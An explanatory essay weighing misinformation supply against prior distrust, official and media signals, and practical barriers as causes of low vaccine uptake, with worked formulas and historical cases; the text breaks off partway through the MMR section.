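# Is the supply of persuasive misinformation the main cause of vaccine hesitancy?

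## What vaccine hesitancy is and how misinformation could lower vaccination

Vaccine hesitancy is reluctance to accept a vaccine that is available. It ranges from mild doubt to settled opposition, and can lead people to delay or refuse a vaccine. It is not new. *Addressing the vaccine confidence gap* (Larson, Cooper and colleagues, 2011) traces public concern about vaccine safety and vaccine laws back to a league that fought compulsory smallpox vaccination in the mid-1800s. Many people now assume that vaccination falls because false claims about vaccines are plentiful and persuasive, and that AI systems able to write persuasive text at almost no cost will reduce it further.

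A false claim lowers vaccination only if people see it, believe it, change their plans because of it and then follow through. Any of these steps can fail, so researchers who measure one step can't assume that the next one follows.

### Uptake, hesitancy and intention

Uptake, which health agencies also call coverage, is the share of an eligible group that has received a vaccine. Intention is what people say they will do about a vaccine, usually on a survey scale. Hesitancy is a state of mind, so it can change while uptake stays the same.

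Whether a child is vaccinated does not depend only on whether the parent is hesitant. A mother might distrust the measles vaccine and worry about it, but still have her daughter vaccinated because the nursery requires it. She is hesitant, yet she adds to uptake. A father might approve of the vaccine but miss his son's appointment because the clinic closes before his shift ends, then forget to make another. He lowers uptake without being hesitant. A campaign against false claims might ease the mother's worry, but it would not get the father's son vaccinated.

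The older standard definition classifies these two parents the wrong way round. *Vaccine hesitancy* (2015), a paper from a working group that advised the World Health Organization (WHO), defines hesitancy as delaying or refusing vaccination although services are available. By that definition the father is arguably hesitant, because he delayed, and the mother is not. WHO has since dropped it. WHO's *Understanding the behavioural and social drivers of vaccine uptake* (2022) describes hesitancy as "a motivational state of being conflicted about, or opposed to, getting vaccinated" and separates it from the resulting behaviour. In WHO's scheme, people's thoughts and feelings about a disease and its vaccine shape their motivation, as do social influences such as family norms and a health worker's recommendation. Practical matters such as cost, ease of access and service quality then affect whether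 that motivation leads to vaccination.

Some researchers, including Alfred et al. (2025), still follow the older usage. *COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy among marginalized populations in the U.S. and Canada* reports critics' objection that writers use "hesitancy" as a blanket explanation for everything that keeps people unvaccinated, including barriers to access. If every unvaccinated person counts as hesitant, then whatever explains hesitancy seems to explain low uptake as well, and obstacles like the father's clinic hours are overlooked.

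Surveys find some people whose vaccination plans differ from what they have done. Of 308 parents in *Characteristics of Vaccine-Hesitant and Nonhesitant Parents in Italy*, 30 (9.7%) had fully vaccinated their first child but did not intend to do so again, and nine (2.9%) had not vaccinated but meant to in future. Most of the rest had vaccinated and would do so again. Plans also change over time. Maciuszek, Polak and Stasiuk (2022), in *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior*, surveyed a representative sample of 918 Poles in February 2021 and again that August. Many who had been undecided or opposed in February had got the vaccine by August, so a forecast based on the February answers would have been too low.

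### False claims, and true reports that mislead

Misinformation means claims that are false by the best available evidence, whether or not the speaker intends to deceive. Vaccine-sceptical content is anything that discourages vaccination, including accurate reports that mislead by emphasis or omission.

It is hard to say whether a true report of a death after vaccination counts as misinformation. In early 2021, news outlets reported that a woman in Utah had died four days after her second dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. NPR's *Few Facts, Millions Of Clicks* (2021), an analysis by the US public radio network of the vaccine stories that drew the most shares, comments and likes, found six articles about her in the top 20 on 11 March alone. A few days later the state medical examiner's office announced that COVID-19 vaccines had caused no deaths in Utah, but the articles were still true. One Facebook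 page with 20,000 followers posted the story with a comment that its owner would not get vaccinated. Yet one of the articles people shared with such comments reported that the woman's father had still decided to get the shot.

The base rate of deaths is missing. Roughly 8,000 people die in the United States every day, and by then more than 85 million Americans, about a quarter of the population, had received at least one dose. At the average national death rate, about 2,000 people in a group that size would die each day of causes unrelated to the vaccine, some of them within days of an injection. A newspaper could accurately report new cases of these deaths every day, even though the vaccine caused none of them.

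Readers can also miss an important fact when few of the many accurate articles on a story report it. In March 2011 the Japanese government suspended two childhood vaccines while it investigated the deaths of four children, and at the end of the month it decided to resume them. When Larson and colleagues searched for the story on 7 April, Google returned more than 85,000 reports. Only three of the first 100 were about the decision to resume, and the highest-ranked of those was 45th.

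The Utah articles are therefore vaccine-sceptical content but not misinformation. A caption stating that the vaccine killed her would be both. Duncan Watts, a co-author of a study of vaccine stories on Facebook, complains in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* that research in this field has "almost universally overlooked" the danger of information that is "merely biased". If true but one-sided stories cause most of the harm, deleting falsehoods will not repair it, and people who blame misinformation in the strict sense are wrong even where media coverage did put others off a vaccine.

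### From supply to uptake

Suppose that somebody publishes a thousand articles claiming that a vaccine causes infertility. That is supply. Some people see some of the articles, which is exposure. Some of those readers come to believe the claim, some of the believers decide against the vaccine, and some of those who decide against it skip an injection that they would otherwise have had. From exposure onwards, a short formula describes the chain:

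**change in uptake = share exposed × effect per exposure on intention × share of that change that becomes action**

The effect per exposure is the average change from seeing a piece of content once, so the formula assumes that each exposed person sees one piece. For repeated exposure, one would multiply by the number of viewings, which generously assumes that the tenth has as much effect as the first. Belief is part of the second factor, because a false belief changes uptake by this route only if it changes a person's plans. Jennifer Allen, the lead author of the Facebook study, combines the first two factors in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024): "Potential harm results from the combination of persuasion and exposure."

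Here is the formula at work in an imaginary country, where every number is invented. One million people are eligible for a vaccine and 80% of them intend to have it. Of those who intend to, 90% get it. Of the others, 40% get it anyway, because an employer or a spouse insists. Uptake is therefore 80%. Now a false story reaches 20% of the population and lowers intention among those people by 2 percentage points. Of the 200,000 who see it, 4,000 change their minds. Their chance of getting the vaccine drops from 90% to 40%, so half of the change in intention becomes action, and 2,000 people go without:

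0.20 × (−2 points) × 0.5 = −0.2 percentage points

Uptake falls from 80% to 79.8%.

The bottleneck is the factor that would alter uptake most if it changed and the others stayed the same. In this country, the bottleneck is practical barriers. Distance, cost, opening hours or a forgotten date cause 80,000 willing people to miss their vaccinations. If reminders and evening clinics enabled half of them to get vaccinated, uptake would rise by 40,000 people, or 4 points. That is twenty times the 2,000 vaccinations that erasing the false story would add. Misinformation would be the bottleneck instead if a false story reached 90% of people and lowered their intention by 10 points, because uptake would then fall by 4.5 points, slightly more than the reminders and clinics could add.

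Misinformation that causes 2,000 missed vaccinations is harmful even if something else is the bottleneck. Anyone who compares the two has to state how large a change they are assuming in each. The comparison above was between removing the whole story and halving the missed appointments. In the formula, doubling any one factor doubles the result, but in practice some factors can change more than others. Exposure can grow fivefold from 20%, but only by about a ninth from 90%.

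The last factor differs between vaccines. In a Polish follow-up study, *Declared Intention to Vaccinate against COVID-19 and Actual Vaccination*, 96.5% of the people who planned to get the COVID-19 vaccine did so, compared with 56% of the undecided and 22% of the unwilling. If the groups differed only in intention, making a willing person unwilling would lower their chance of vaccination by about 75 percentage points, so roughly three-quarters of a change in intention would become action. Making a willing person undecided would lower it by only about 40 points.

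For influenza the gap looks narrower. Among 547 health workers in *Factors associated with the transformation of intention into action in influenza vaccination*, 69.6% of those who intended to have the vaccine had received it in the previous season, compared with 13.4% of those who did not intend to, a difference of 56 points. An older finding cited in *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)* implies a gap nearer 50 points, since about half of the people who meant to get a seasonal flu shot got one and almost nobody else did. These gaps probably overstate the effect of intention alone, because willing people also differ from unwilling ones in habit and in access to a clinic. The health workers also reported their intentions and vaccination history in the same survey, so one answer may have influenced the other.

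The formula starts with exposure, which is only loosely linked to supply. People have limited time, platforms rank what appears in a feed, and a second article on a website mostly reaches the people who read the first. If twice as many articles compete for the same readers, each may get half the views. A single item can also get more views than thousands of others combined. MIT Sloan reports that one suggestive mainstream headline about a doctor's death after vaccination got 54.9 million Facebook views, more than six times the total for all the flagged misinformation in the same data.

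Facebook began to remove vaccine misinformation during the pandemic, which offered a test of whether cutting supply reduces exposure. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues compared trends before and after the policy. They found that Facebook had removed some antivaccine content, but overall engagement with such content had not decreased. Engagement may have "shifted, rather than decreased", according to IDDP's *How Covid misinformation stayed one step ahead of Facebook*, in which Broniatowski points to the demand for this material. Engagement means likes, comments and shares, which are only a rough guide to how many people saw something, so the evidence about exposure is indirect. It still counts against the idea that exposure simply follows supply.

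Italian data are consistent with that idea but cannot show what extra supply would have done alone, because demand rose at the same time. Brugnoli, Delmastro and Gupta (2025), in *Dynamics and triggers of misinformation on vaccines*, counted social media posts about vaccines from news sources with a record of spreading misinformation. From before the pandemic to during it, these posts rose from 7,567 to 36,980, and interactions with them from 1.8 million to 9.1 million. Both grew about fivefold, so the average post drew about as much response as before. But the pandemic had also made Italians more interested in vaccines generally. Interactions with reliable sources grew more than twentyfold over the same period, and the questionable sources' share of all interactions fell from a third to a tenth.

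### Odds ratios

Many vaccination researchers report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to mistake for ratios of percentages. The odds of vaccination are the share of people vaccinated divided by the share not vaccinated, so they are 1 at 50% uptake (50/50) and 9 at 90% uptake (90/10). An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

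An odds ratio of 1.5 multiplies the odds of vaccination by 1.5. If uptake starts at 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5, and uptake rises to 60% (1.5 divided by 2.5). If uptake starts at 90%, the odds rise from 9 to 13.5, and uptake rises to about 93% (13.5 divided by 14.5). Because the increase is ten percentage points in the first case and about three in the second, the odds ratio means little without the starting uptake. Dividing the odds by 1.5 lowers uptake from 50% to 40%, or from 90% to about 86%.

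### Why measles needs about 95% coverage

When vaccination coverage is already high, a drop of three or four percentage points can still matter a great deal, and measles is the clearest case. The virus stays in the air for a couple of hours, so people can catch it without meeting an infected person. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia calls measles one of the most contagious diseases and the first to return when vaccination rates drop.

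An outbreak dies out when each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person. Suppose a measles case would infect 15 people if nobody were immune, which is within the range epidemiologists commonly use. To bring 15 down to one, 14 of the 15 must be immune, or about 93%. Two doses of vaccine leave a few percent of people unprotected, so coverage must be slightly higher, at around 95%. WHO recommends this threshold for two doses, according to *Social clustering of unvaccinated children in schools in the Netherlands*. For mumps and rubella the threshold is 80%, which the same calculation gives for a disease whose cases would each infect five people. Coverage in US kindergartens is now below the measles threshold, at 92.4%, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). PBS News' *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?*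 (2026) confirmed days later that the US had lost its elimination status, which means the virus had spread there continuously for at least a year.

The sum assumes that people mix at random, which they do not. If national coverage falls from 95% to 93% and every school shares the fall equally, the number of unvaccinated pupils in every hundred rises from five to seven. If the whole fall happens in a tenth of the schools, coverage in those schools drops from 95% to 75%, and one infected child there can start a large outbreak. Similarly, the 2,000 people who skipped the vaccine in the imaginary country would pose little danger if they lived scattered across it, but much more if they all lived in the same two towns.

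The standard example is the Netherlands, which has had repeated outbreaks of measles, mumps and rubella even though its average coverage for the combined MMR vaccine is among the highest in Europe. Dutch parents are free to found and choose schools that match their convictions, so unvaccinated children tend to attend the same schools. *Estimating the risk and spatial spread of measles in populations* mapped the links between all Dutch schools formed by siblings who attend different ones. It found that schools with low uptake were closely connected, so an infection can spread from one to another through families. According to *Are all underimmunized measles clusters equally critical?*, the 2019 outbreak in the United States showed that unvaccinated people living close together can produce an epidemic even in a region whose overall coverage is high enough for herd immunity.

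## Four explanations for low vaccination

Measles can return when vaccination coverage falls by only a few percentage points, so governments want to know what causes these falls. In March 2026 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, asked for evidence on why childhood vaccination coverage in England had declined over the past decade (Association of Directors of Public Health, *The House of Lords Special Inquiry Committee into childhood vaccination rates*, 2026). It received conflicting answers. A group of psychologists and public health researchers told it that misinformation has a clear causal role, while the Association listed access and awareness first among the barriers.

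Most explanations of low vaccination stress one of four things: a plentiful supply of misinformation, distrust that people felt before they saw any of it, the conduct of officials and the news media, or practical barriers. An explanation for steadily low coverage may not explain a fall. For example, a clinic's closing at five can explain why a town's coverage has stayed at 88% for twenty years, but it can explain a sudden drop from 92% to 80% only if the clinic used to stay open later.

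### Misinformation supply

*Written Evidence (CVX0016)*, submitted to the committee by Sander van der Linden, Roozenbeek and colleagues, argues that misinformation contributes to low vaccination. Van der Linden is a social psychologist at the University of Cambridge who works on making people more resistant to false claims. The submission traces the steps from the supply of misinformation to vaccine uptake.

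Scare stories are as old as vaccines. Early opponents warned that the smallpox vaccine, which came from cowpox, would turn people into human-cow hybrids. According to van der Linden and colleagues, well-funded groups now produce such material, a few social media accounts spread much of it, and easy translation carries it across borders. They also cite a map of Facebook networks in which antivaccine clusters grew rapidly and appealed to undecided users. The argument depends on those undecided users, because false claims can't lower uptake much if they reach only people who had already decided to refuse.

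Experiments have linked seeing misinformation to a weaker intention to get vaccinated. Sahil Loomba and colleagues (2021) showed people in the UK and the US five social media posts containing misinformation about the COVID-19 vaccine, and slightly fewer of them then said they would "definitely" get it. This summary of the study comes from *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement by van der Linden, Dolores Albarracín and others for the American Psychological Association.

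The link from intention to uptake is less direct. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that exposure to online misinformation is associated with lower uptake, and that UK regions where people are worse at recognising misinformation vaccinate less. These regions may also differ in trust or access to clinics. The Lords evidence also cites past falls in uptake. British uptake of the MMR vaccine dropped after a fraudulent 1998 study by Andrew Wakefield suggested that it causes autism. Uptake of the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer, collapsed in Japan and fell steeply in Ireland after false reports of side effects. Van der Linden and colleagues admit that the timing of the MMR fall is not causal evidence, but they write that "there is no other known reason" for so large a drop, which people who favour the other explanations dispute.

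These claims are more modest than the popular view. Van der Linden and colleagues say that misinformation plays a causal role but is not the only driver, and they do not call it the main cause. They also praise appointment reminders, which do not correct misinformation. Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural interventions to reduce vaccine hesitancy driven by misinformation on social media*, go further and attribute strong effects on behaviour to what people read on social media, but they too name other causes, including low trust in governments and genuine safety concerns. Misinformation would be the main cause only if it prevented more vaccinations than distrust, official conduct or barriers do, and neither group makes that comparison.

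### Prior distrust

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, reverses the order. He thinks that people are reluctant first and find their reasons afterwards.

Mercier argues that vaccination seems strange to anyone who knows nothing about it. In a podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he asks listeners to imagine a tribe that takes blood from a sick cow and puts it into a healthy baby, which would look mad to an outsider. His book *Not Born Yesterday* argues that people reject messages that clash with what they already think unless they have good arguments or a source they trust. *Cognitive Obstacles to Pro-Vaccination Beliefs* (2015) applies this to vaccines, arguing that trust and argument can spread a counterintuitive belief, but only under some conditions. Trust in doctors lets parents override their intuition against vaccination, but without that trust the intuition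 remains, even if nobody has told them a false story.

Mercier's best evidence is that opposition to vaccination is much the same everywhere, though the reasons given for it differ. By his account, every society has a few percent of people who firmly oppose vaccination and perhaps another 10 to 20 percent who hesitate. In the West their stated reason has lately been autism, and elsewhere it has been sterility or AIDS. If the autism story were the cause, there should be fewer objectors in countries where people never heard it. Mercier sees the same pattern in bloodletting. Western physicians justified it with the theory of humours, inherited from ancient Greece and Rome, but about a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, including many that had never heard of the theory. He concludes that the theory came later, to justify something people already found appealing.

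Mercier and Sacha Altay also question whether false beliefs affect behaviour much. *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022) distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which have only a limited effect on behaviour. In the interview, Mercier gives the example of a worker who has seen the boss shredding documents and keeps quiet out of fear. Someone who believes that the CIA organised the 9/11 attacks will tell anybody who listens, which would be reckless if they held the belief intuitively, as the worker does. Mercier and Altay argue that most widespread false beliefs are reflective and rarely cause costly behaviour directly.

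Evidence about audiences supports the same conclusion. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review research on false and extremist content and conclude that most people see little of it, while the small minority who see a lot have often gone looking for it. In one data set from 2016 to 2019, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content. Budak and colleagues also object to the claim that social media caused vaccination to drop, because opposition to vaccines is centuries older than Facebook and nobody knows how strong it would be today without Facebook. They think the risk of harm is greatest among the heaviest consumers, and want more research on that group. Platforms put less effort into moderation outside the United States and Western Europe, so Budak and colleagues expect exposure to be higher there.

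This explanation doesn't easily account for change over time. If dislike of vaccines is part of human nature, it was also present while coverage was rising, so something else, presumably trust, must have changed when coverage fell. Mercier himself told Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* that the French quickly went from 80% hesitant to 80% in favour of COVID-19 vaccines once they saw that the vaccines worked. If good news can raise support that much, bad news might lower it. The skewed audience for antivaccine pages also doesn't show whether the pages changed readers' minds. A father who reads them every day may have firmly opposed vaccines before he found them, or he may have been only worried until the pages persuaded him.

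### Signals from officials and the news media

Few parents can judge a vaccine trial for themselves, but they can notice when the health minister seems unsure, the family doctor hesitates, or the evening news presents the question as open. Heidi Larson, an anthropologist who directs the Vaccine Confidence Project in London, has long argued that acceptance depends on trust in such sources as well as on scientific evidence.

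Larson and colleagues separate the events that start public concern from the conditions that keep it going. A death after an injection, new research or a change in official recommendations can start it. Whether the concern then fades depends on news coverage, how persistent the rumours are, and how the authorities have treated people before. In northern Nigeria, for instance, people suspected that an earlier trial by the drug company Pfizer had killed children, which undermined their trust in a polio campaign. Disagreement between authorities is especially damaging. In 1998 France suspended hepatitis B vaccination against WHO's recommendation, and ten years later coverage with all three doses was only 30%. Journalists add to public concern when, for the sake of balance, they give fringe opinions as much space as the scientific consensus.

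In this account, people's trust in an official depends on whether they think the official has expertise, is open and honest, and cares about them. An official who is right about the science can therefore still lose the public's trust.

Paul Bellaby, a British professor, thinks that something like this happened with MMR. Bellaby (2003), in *Communication and miscommunication of risk*, describes parents who already suspected the authorities of covering up inconvenient truths, because of the way they had handled BSE ("mad cow disease"). After the Wakefield scare broke, the chief medical officer would not sanction separate vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella. He had a sensible reason, since each child would then need six injections and fewer children would complete the course. Many parents, Bellaby thinks, probably took this as an insult to their competence. Two years later he blamed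 the fall on a failure of leadership by health professionals, and not on Wakefield or the parents who took him seriously, according to Newswise's *Has the UK government lost the battle over MMR?*

He assigns the news media a smaller role than Larson does. He accepts that journalists may have helped miscommunicate the risk, but denies that parents simply followed them.

Parents can hesitate to vaccinate without believing anything false. *Parents' champions vs. vested interests* reports on focus groups with 72 British parents, who generally found the evidence linking MMR to autism unconvincing. But they also thought better evidence might turn up later, and they were unwilling to discount other parents who believed the vaccine had harmed their child. These views contain little that a fact-checker could correct, and one might expect them from people who have watched broadcasters treat the experts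 and their critics as equals.

This explanation is hard to test because officials seldom waver without a reason. Japan stopped actively recommending the HPV vaccine because of reports of side effects, so van der Linden and colleagues attribute the collapse in vaccination that followed to misinformation. Someone who stresses official signals would blame the government's decision instead. Perhaps both were necessary. Separating their effects requires comparing scares in which officials gave way with scares in which they held firm.

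### Practical barriers

Many unvaccinated people have nothing against vaccines. Public health researchers often sort the causes of low uptake under five headings, the "5As". Access is whether people can get to a vaccination service or be reached by one. Affordability covers lost time and wages as well as the price. Awareness means knowing that a vaccine is due and where to get it. Acceptance is willingness to have it, and activation is the prompt, such as a text message, that gets willing people to make an appointment. Misinformation mainly affects acceptance, and the other four causes have little to do with it. The scheme doesn't show how many people each cause affects.

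Several British sources put these other causes first. ADPH's *Childhood vaccinations* (2026) acknowledges that misinformation online is growing but describes public confidence as relatively strong. The main barriers it lists are access, limited awareness, confusion over who is eligible, safety concerns, and practical problems such as the time an appointment takes. The British Islamic Medical Association, in a summary of its evidence (BIMA 2026), blames falling uptake primarily on structural inequalities and access barriers. *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom* reports that Gypsy, Roma and Traveller women in a focus group understood and viewed MMR in much the same way as everyone else. It attributes low coverage in these communities chiefly to inflexible access and poor services.

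Health workers may not notice problems with access. According to an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, professionals in one survey saw misinformation as a key barrier for parents, while the parents talked about the practicalities of access and wanted continuity of care.

Albarracín, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues pooled 88 randomised trials of ways to raise vaccination. Easier access had the largest effect, and correcting misinformation had no detectable effect, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Meta-Analysis Pinpoints What Vaccination Intervention Strategies Different Countries Should Adopt*. She concludes that correcting misinformation "does not ensure health behaviors like vaccination".

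But a remedy's success or failure doesn't always reveal the cause. Reminders might raise uptake in a town where a rumour had lowered it, and a correction might fail in the same town because it came too late or from someone nobody trusted. BIMA calls the inequalities it describes longstanding, so they explain well why some groups have always had lower coverage. They explain a recent decline poorly, unless services have got worse or families have less time. Interviews may also understate parents' fears, since some parents probably find it easier to talk about an awkward appointment.

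### What each explanation predicts

Few of these researchers have taken a position on every point below, so most of the entries are inferences from their premises. Each column is filled in on the assumption that its explanation is the main one.

| | Misinformation supply | Prior distrust | Officials and news media | Practical barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When uptake fell in the past** | After a false claim spread widely | After people lost trust, whatever claim they cited | After officials changed course or a scare led the news | After services got worse or harder to afford |
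| **Who sees false claims** | Many undecided people, some of whom then refuse | Mostly people who already object | Many people, once mainstream outlets repeat them | Perhaps many, but few of them miss a vaccination because of it |
| **Correcting false beliefs** | Raises uptake | Changes the reasons people give, but few decisions | Works if it comes from someone people trust | Does little |
| **Easier access** | Helps people who still want the vaccine | Helps, but not those who object | Helps, but can't stop a scare | Raises uptake a great deal |
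| **Cheap AI persuasion** | Lowers uptake by adding to supply | Does little, because demand limits exposure | Does little unless officials or news outlets take it up | Does little |

Past falls in vaccine uptake can help identify causes because we know when they happened. If uptake was already dropping before a false claim became well known, the claim didn't start the drop. If uptake stayed steady through months of rumours and fell in the week a minister gave in, the minister's decision looks more important than the rumours.

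Proponents of these explanations have said a little about AI. Van der Linden and colleagues worry about bots and generative AI that imitate real people in coordinated campaigns, and want regulators to make such manipulation more expensive. That would help only if the amount of manipulation matters, and Mercier doubts that it matters much. According to his interviewer on 80,000 Hours, he thinks most stories about AI making misinformation radically worse are "mostly nonsense".

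Mercier's theory allows AI more influence than this suggests, though. He argues that people resist mass messages partly because they can't exchange arguments with the sender. In laboratory studies he describes, people readily abandon a wrong answer to a logic puzzle when somebody gives them a good argument for the right one. A chatbot can answer objections, which a leaflet or a video can't. So someone who accepts Mercier's account might expect another million antivaccine articles to change very little, but still expect a patient conversation with an AI system to change some minds. If he is right that people respond to good arguments, such conversations should be more persuasive when they argue for vaccines than against them.

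### Where the explanations conflict

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A mother with mild doubts may accept a vaccine for her son if a nurse offers it at his school, but not if she has to give up half a day's pay to get it. If he misses the dose because of this, both her doubts and the cost are causes, and removing either would have prevented it. Misinformation can also create distrust that later looks as if it had been there all along. *Understanding COVID‐19 misinformation and vaccine hesitancy in context*, based on interviews in Bradford in 2020, found that false claims about COVID-19 had left some people confused, distressed and mistrustful, and that these people were less inclined to accept a future vaccine. In evidence to the UK Parliament, a witness cited access barriers, misinformation and trust as reasons for low uptake in Black and African communities.

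Some of these researchers have also put their names to the same documents. Larson signed van der Linden's evidence to the House of Lords. Van der Linden and Albarracín both co-wrote the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, which concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. Both can accept that conclusion without changing their views much, because the harm also depends on exposure.

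However, only one of these four explanations can be right about the main cause in a given place, and a health department with a fixed budget has to choose between advertisements that warn people about manipulation and clinics that open in the evening.

Researchers disagree most deeply about whether reluctance or misinformation comes first. Van der Linden and colleagues answer arguments like Mercier's with a Dutch household study, in which people who were more susceptible to misinformation were more hesitant, and greater trust in vaccination did not cancel the difference. They infer that the "real" problem is not necessarily distrust, inequality or polarisation. The study is evidence against the idea that distrust explains everything. But it can't show that susceptibility came before hesitancy, because people who already distrust official sources may do badly on a test of susceptibility for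 that reason.

An experiment that assigned exposure at random and then checked vaccination records would be much better evidence, but researchers can seldom run one. *Misinformed about misinformation* adds that platforms are closing programmes that shared data with researchers, which leaves few opportunities to study the harm. A lack of proof that misinformation lowers uptake is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't.

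### How broadly to define misinformation

Policy makers and the public widely accept that social media are full of "fake news", according to Scientific American, but academics disagree about how large the problem is, partly because they define misinformation differently. If it means fabricated stories made to look like news, it makes up about 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption, according to a 2020 study that the Pulitzer Center describes. Jon Roozenbeek, one of van der Linden's co-authors, says there that on this definition "you don't really see it very much".

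Van der Linden and Kyrychenko's *A broader view of misinformation reveals potential for intervention* (2024) uses a much wider definition of misinformation, which includes content that contains some facts but is otherwise manipulative. The evidence to the Lords also counts material that relies on well-known propaganda tactics. Ruggeri and colleagues count only false or inaccurate information promoted as fact, although Kai Ruggeri also signed the Lords evidence. A 2023 survey of 150 misinformation experts found that they often disagreed about which kinds of content qualify.

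Van der Linden and colleagues count the widely viewed Facebook headline about a doctor's death after vaccination as misinformation, and therefore as evidence that misinformation does great harm. Many of the studies that Budak and colleagues rely on count visits to websites known to be untrustworthy, so they miss a suggestive headline in a respectable newspaper, and misinformation looks rare. If misinformation means only false claims, the headline is vaccine-sceptical content and supports the explanation that stresses the news media. Nobody here disagrees about the headline itself. Budak and colleagues agree that politicians and journalists often spread falsehoods to far larger audiences than those falsehoods reach directly online. Duncan Watts co-wrote both their paper and the Facebook study that van der Linden and colleagues cite as evidence against the idea that fact-checked falsehoods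 are the main danger.

Government statements can also fit more than one explanation. US health officials have published web pages that describe links between MMR and autism as uncertain. Van der Linden and colleagues count this as misinformation that has become official policy. In Larson's earlier work, it would count as one of the changes in official advice that start public concern. Both labels fit, but the choice between them affects how people respond, because a programme that removes false posts from social media does not change what a health ministry publishes.

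A very wide definition also makes the supply explanation hard to refute. Every vaccine scare contains something misleading, so every fall in uptake after a scare would count as evidence for the explanation, even if the fall began when officials wavered. Such cases don't support the claim that cheap AI text will lower vaccination, because much of the persuasion came from a newspaper's reputation or a minister's authority.

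Some of the disagreement would remain however "misinformation" was defined. Adams and colleagues (2023), in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, object that nobody has established that misinformed beliefs cause harmful behaviour. The same objection can be made without the word, by asking how many of the people who saw the headline about the doctor would otherwise have had the vaccine.

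## What caused the large falls in vaccination before 2020

People who argue about vaccine misinformation cite the same few episodes. Whooping cough vaccination collapsed in Britain in the 1970s, and MMR vaccination fell there around 2000. Several states in northern Nigeria stopped polio vaccination in 2003. HPV vaccination fell sharply among girls in Japan, Denmark and Ireland in the 2010s. Each time, a prominent person had claimed that the vaccine harmed children. But doctors also disagreed, ministers changed policy, and earlier scandals had damaged trust, so the claim is only one possible cause.

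| Vaccine and place | Uptake before | Lowest uptake | Uptake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough, Britain | 78.5% (children born in 1971) | 37% (born in 1974); about 30% in 1978 | 92% (1992) |
| MMR, England | 91.8% (1996) | 79.9% (2004) | 92.3% (2014–15) |
| Polio, northern Nigeria | No comparable figure | Kano state halted campaigns for about a year from mid-2003 | Campaigns resumed in mid-2004 |
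| HPV, Japan | About 70% (girls born in the later 1990s) | Below 1% (born from about 2002) | Rising since about 2021 |
| HPV, Denmark | About 90% (before the scare) | About 40% (2015–16) | About 80% (2019) |
| HPV, Ireland | 87% (2014–15) | 51% (2016–17) | About 70% (2018–19) |

Some of these figures are grouped by children's year of birth and others by calendar or school year, so a difference of a few points between rows means little.

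### Whooping cough vaccine in Britain

In 1973 the *Birmingham Post* featured two mothers, Rosemary Fox and Rene Lennon, whose daughters had become disabled after polio vaccinations. Hundreds of parents wrote to them, and about two-thirds blamed the whooping cough vaccine, according to *Vaccinating Britain*, a history of postwar British vaccination (Millward, 2019). Fox chose to campaign mainly about the whooping cough vaccine. She wanted the state to compensate families, and insisted that she was not against vaccination.

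In January 1974, doctors at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, published a paper on 35 children who had developed serious neurological illness soon after receiving the whooping cough vaccine. The cases came from 11 years of admissions, and 12 of the children had shown warning signs, such as convulsions, before they were vaccinated. These details come from *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare* (Prabhu, 2025), written for the vaccine alliance Gavi. The doctors acknowledged that some babies would by chance fall ill soon after an injection, but still thought the vaccine was probably to blame.

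Their claim may not have counted as misinformation at the time. The first large study, of 1,000 children admitted to hospital between 1976 and 1979, estimated that the vaccine caused lasting damage once in every 310,000 injections. The health department considered this risk small enough to keep recommending the vaccine. A later re-analysis of the same data and several new studies found no evidence of permanent harm. A mother who worried in 1976 was therefore not rejecting a settled answer, though she was probably wrong about whether the vaccine or the disease was the greater risk.

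She might not have heard that recommendation from her own doctor. In a 1977 survey by *The Times*, 47 of 97 general practitioners said they would not recommend the vaccine unless the parent asked for it. Gordon Stewart, a professor of public health at Glasgow, spoke against it for years. George Dick, who sat on the government's vaccination committee, alleged that the vaccine caused up to 80 cases of brain damage a year. That committee continued to support the vaccine, but the committee responsible for drug safety wanted to wait for full results. Ministers put off a national publicity campaign because they feared drawing attention to the dispute.

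Practical barriers can't explain the fall. Babies usually got the whooping cough vaccine in the same injection as the diphtheria and tetanus vaccines, and uptake of those two held up fairly well. Parents were still bringing their babies to the clinic, where doctors gave the babies a version without the whooping cough component. A general loss of faith in medicine doesn't explain the fall well either. Jeffrey Baker's essay *The pertussis vaccine controversy in Great Britain, 1974-1986* places the scare in a tradition of suspicion among the British public and some doctors that goes back to compulsory vaccination in the nineteenth century. This may be why people readily believed the claim. But the tradition already existed in 1971, when nearly four in five babies got the vaccine.

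The disease itself seems to have changed some parents' minds first. An epidemic between 1977 and 1979 brought more than 102,500 reported cases and killed an estimated 36 children. By December 1977 parents were rushing to get the vaccine they had refused, and Millward's article *A Disability Act?* records that they caused a shortage the following summer. The Vaccine Damage Payments Act, which granted the compensation Fox wanted, did not pass until 1979, and the reassuring studies came later. Newspaper advertisements and a second epidemic in 1982 followed, and uptake climbed through the 1980s.

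### MMR in Britain

Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet* described twelve children with bowel problems and developmental disorders. It stated that it had not proved a link with the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. But at the press conference about the paper, Wakefield urged parents to get a separate vaccine against each disease.

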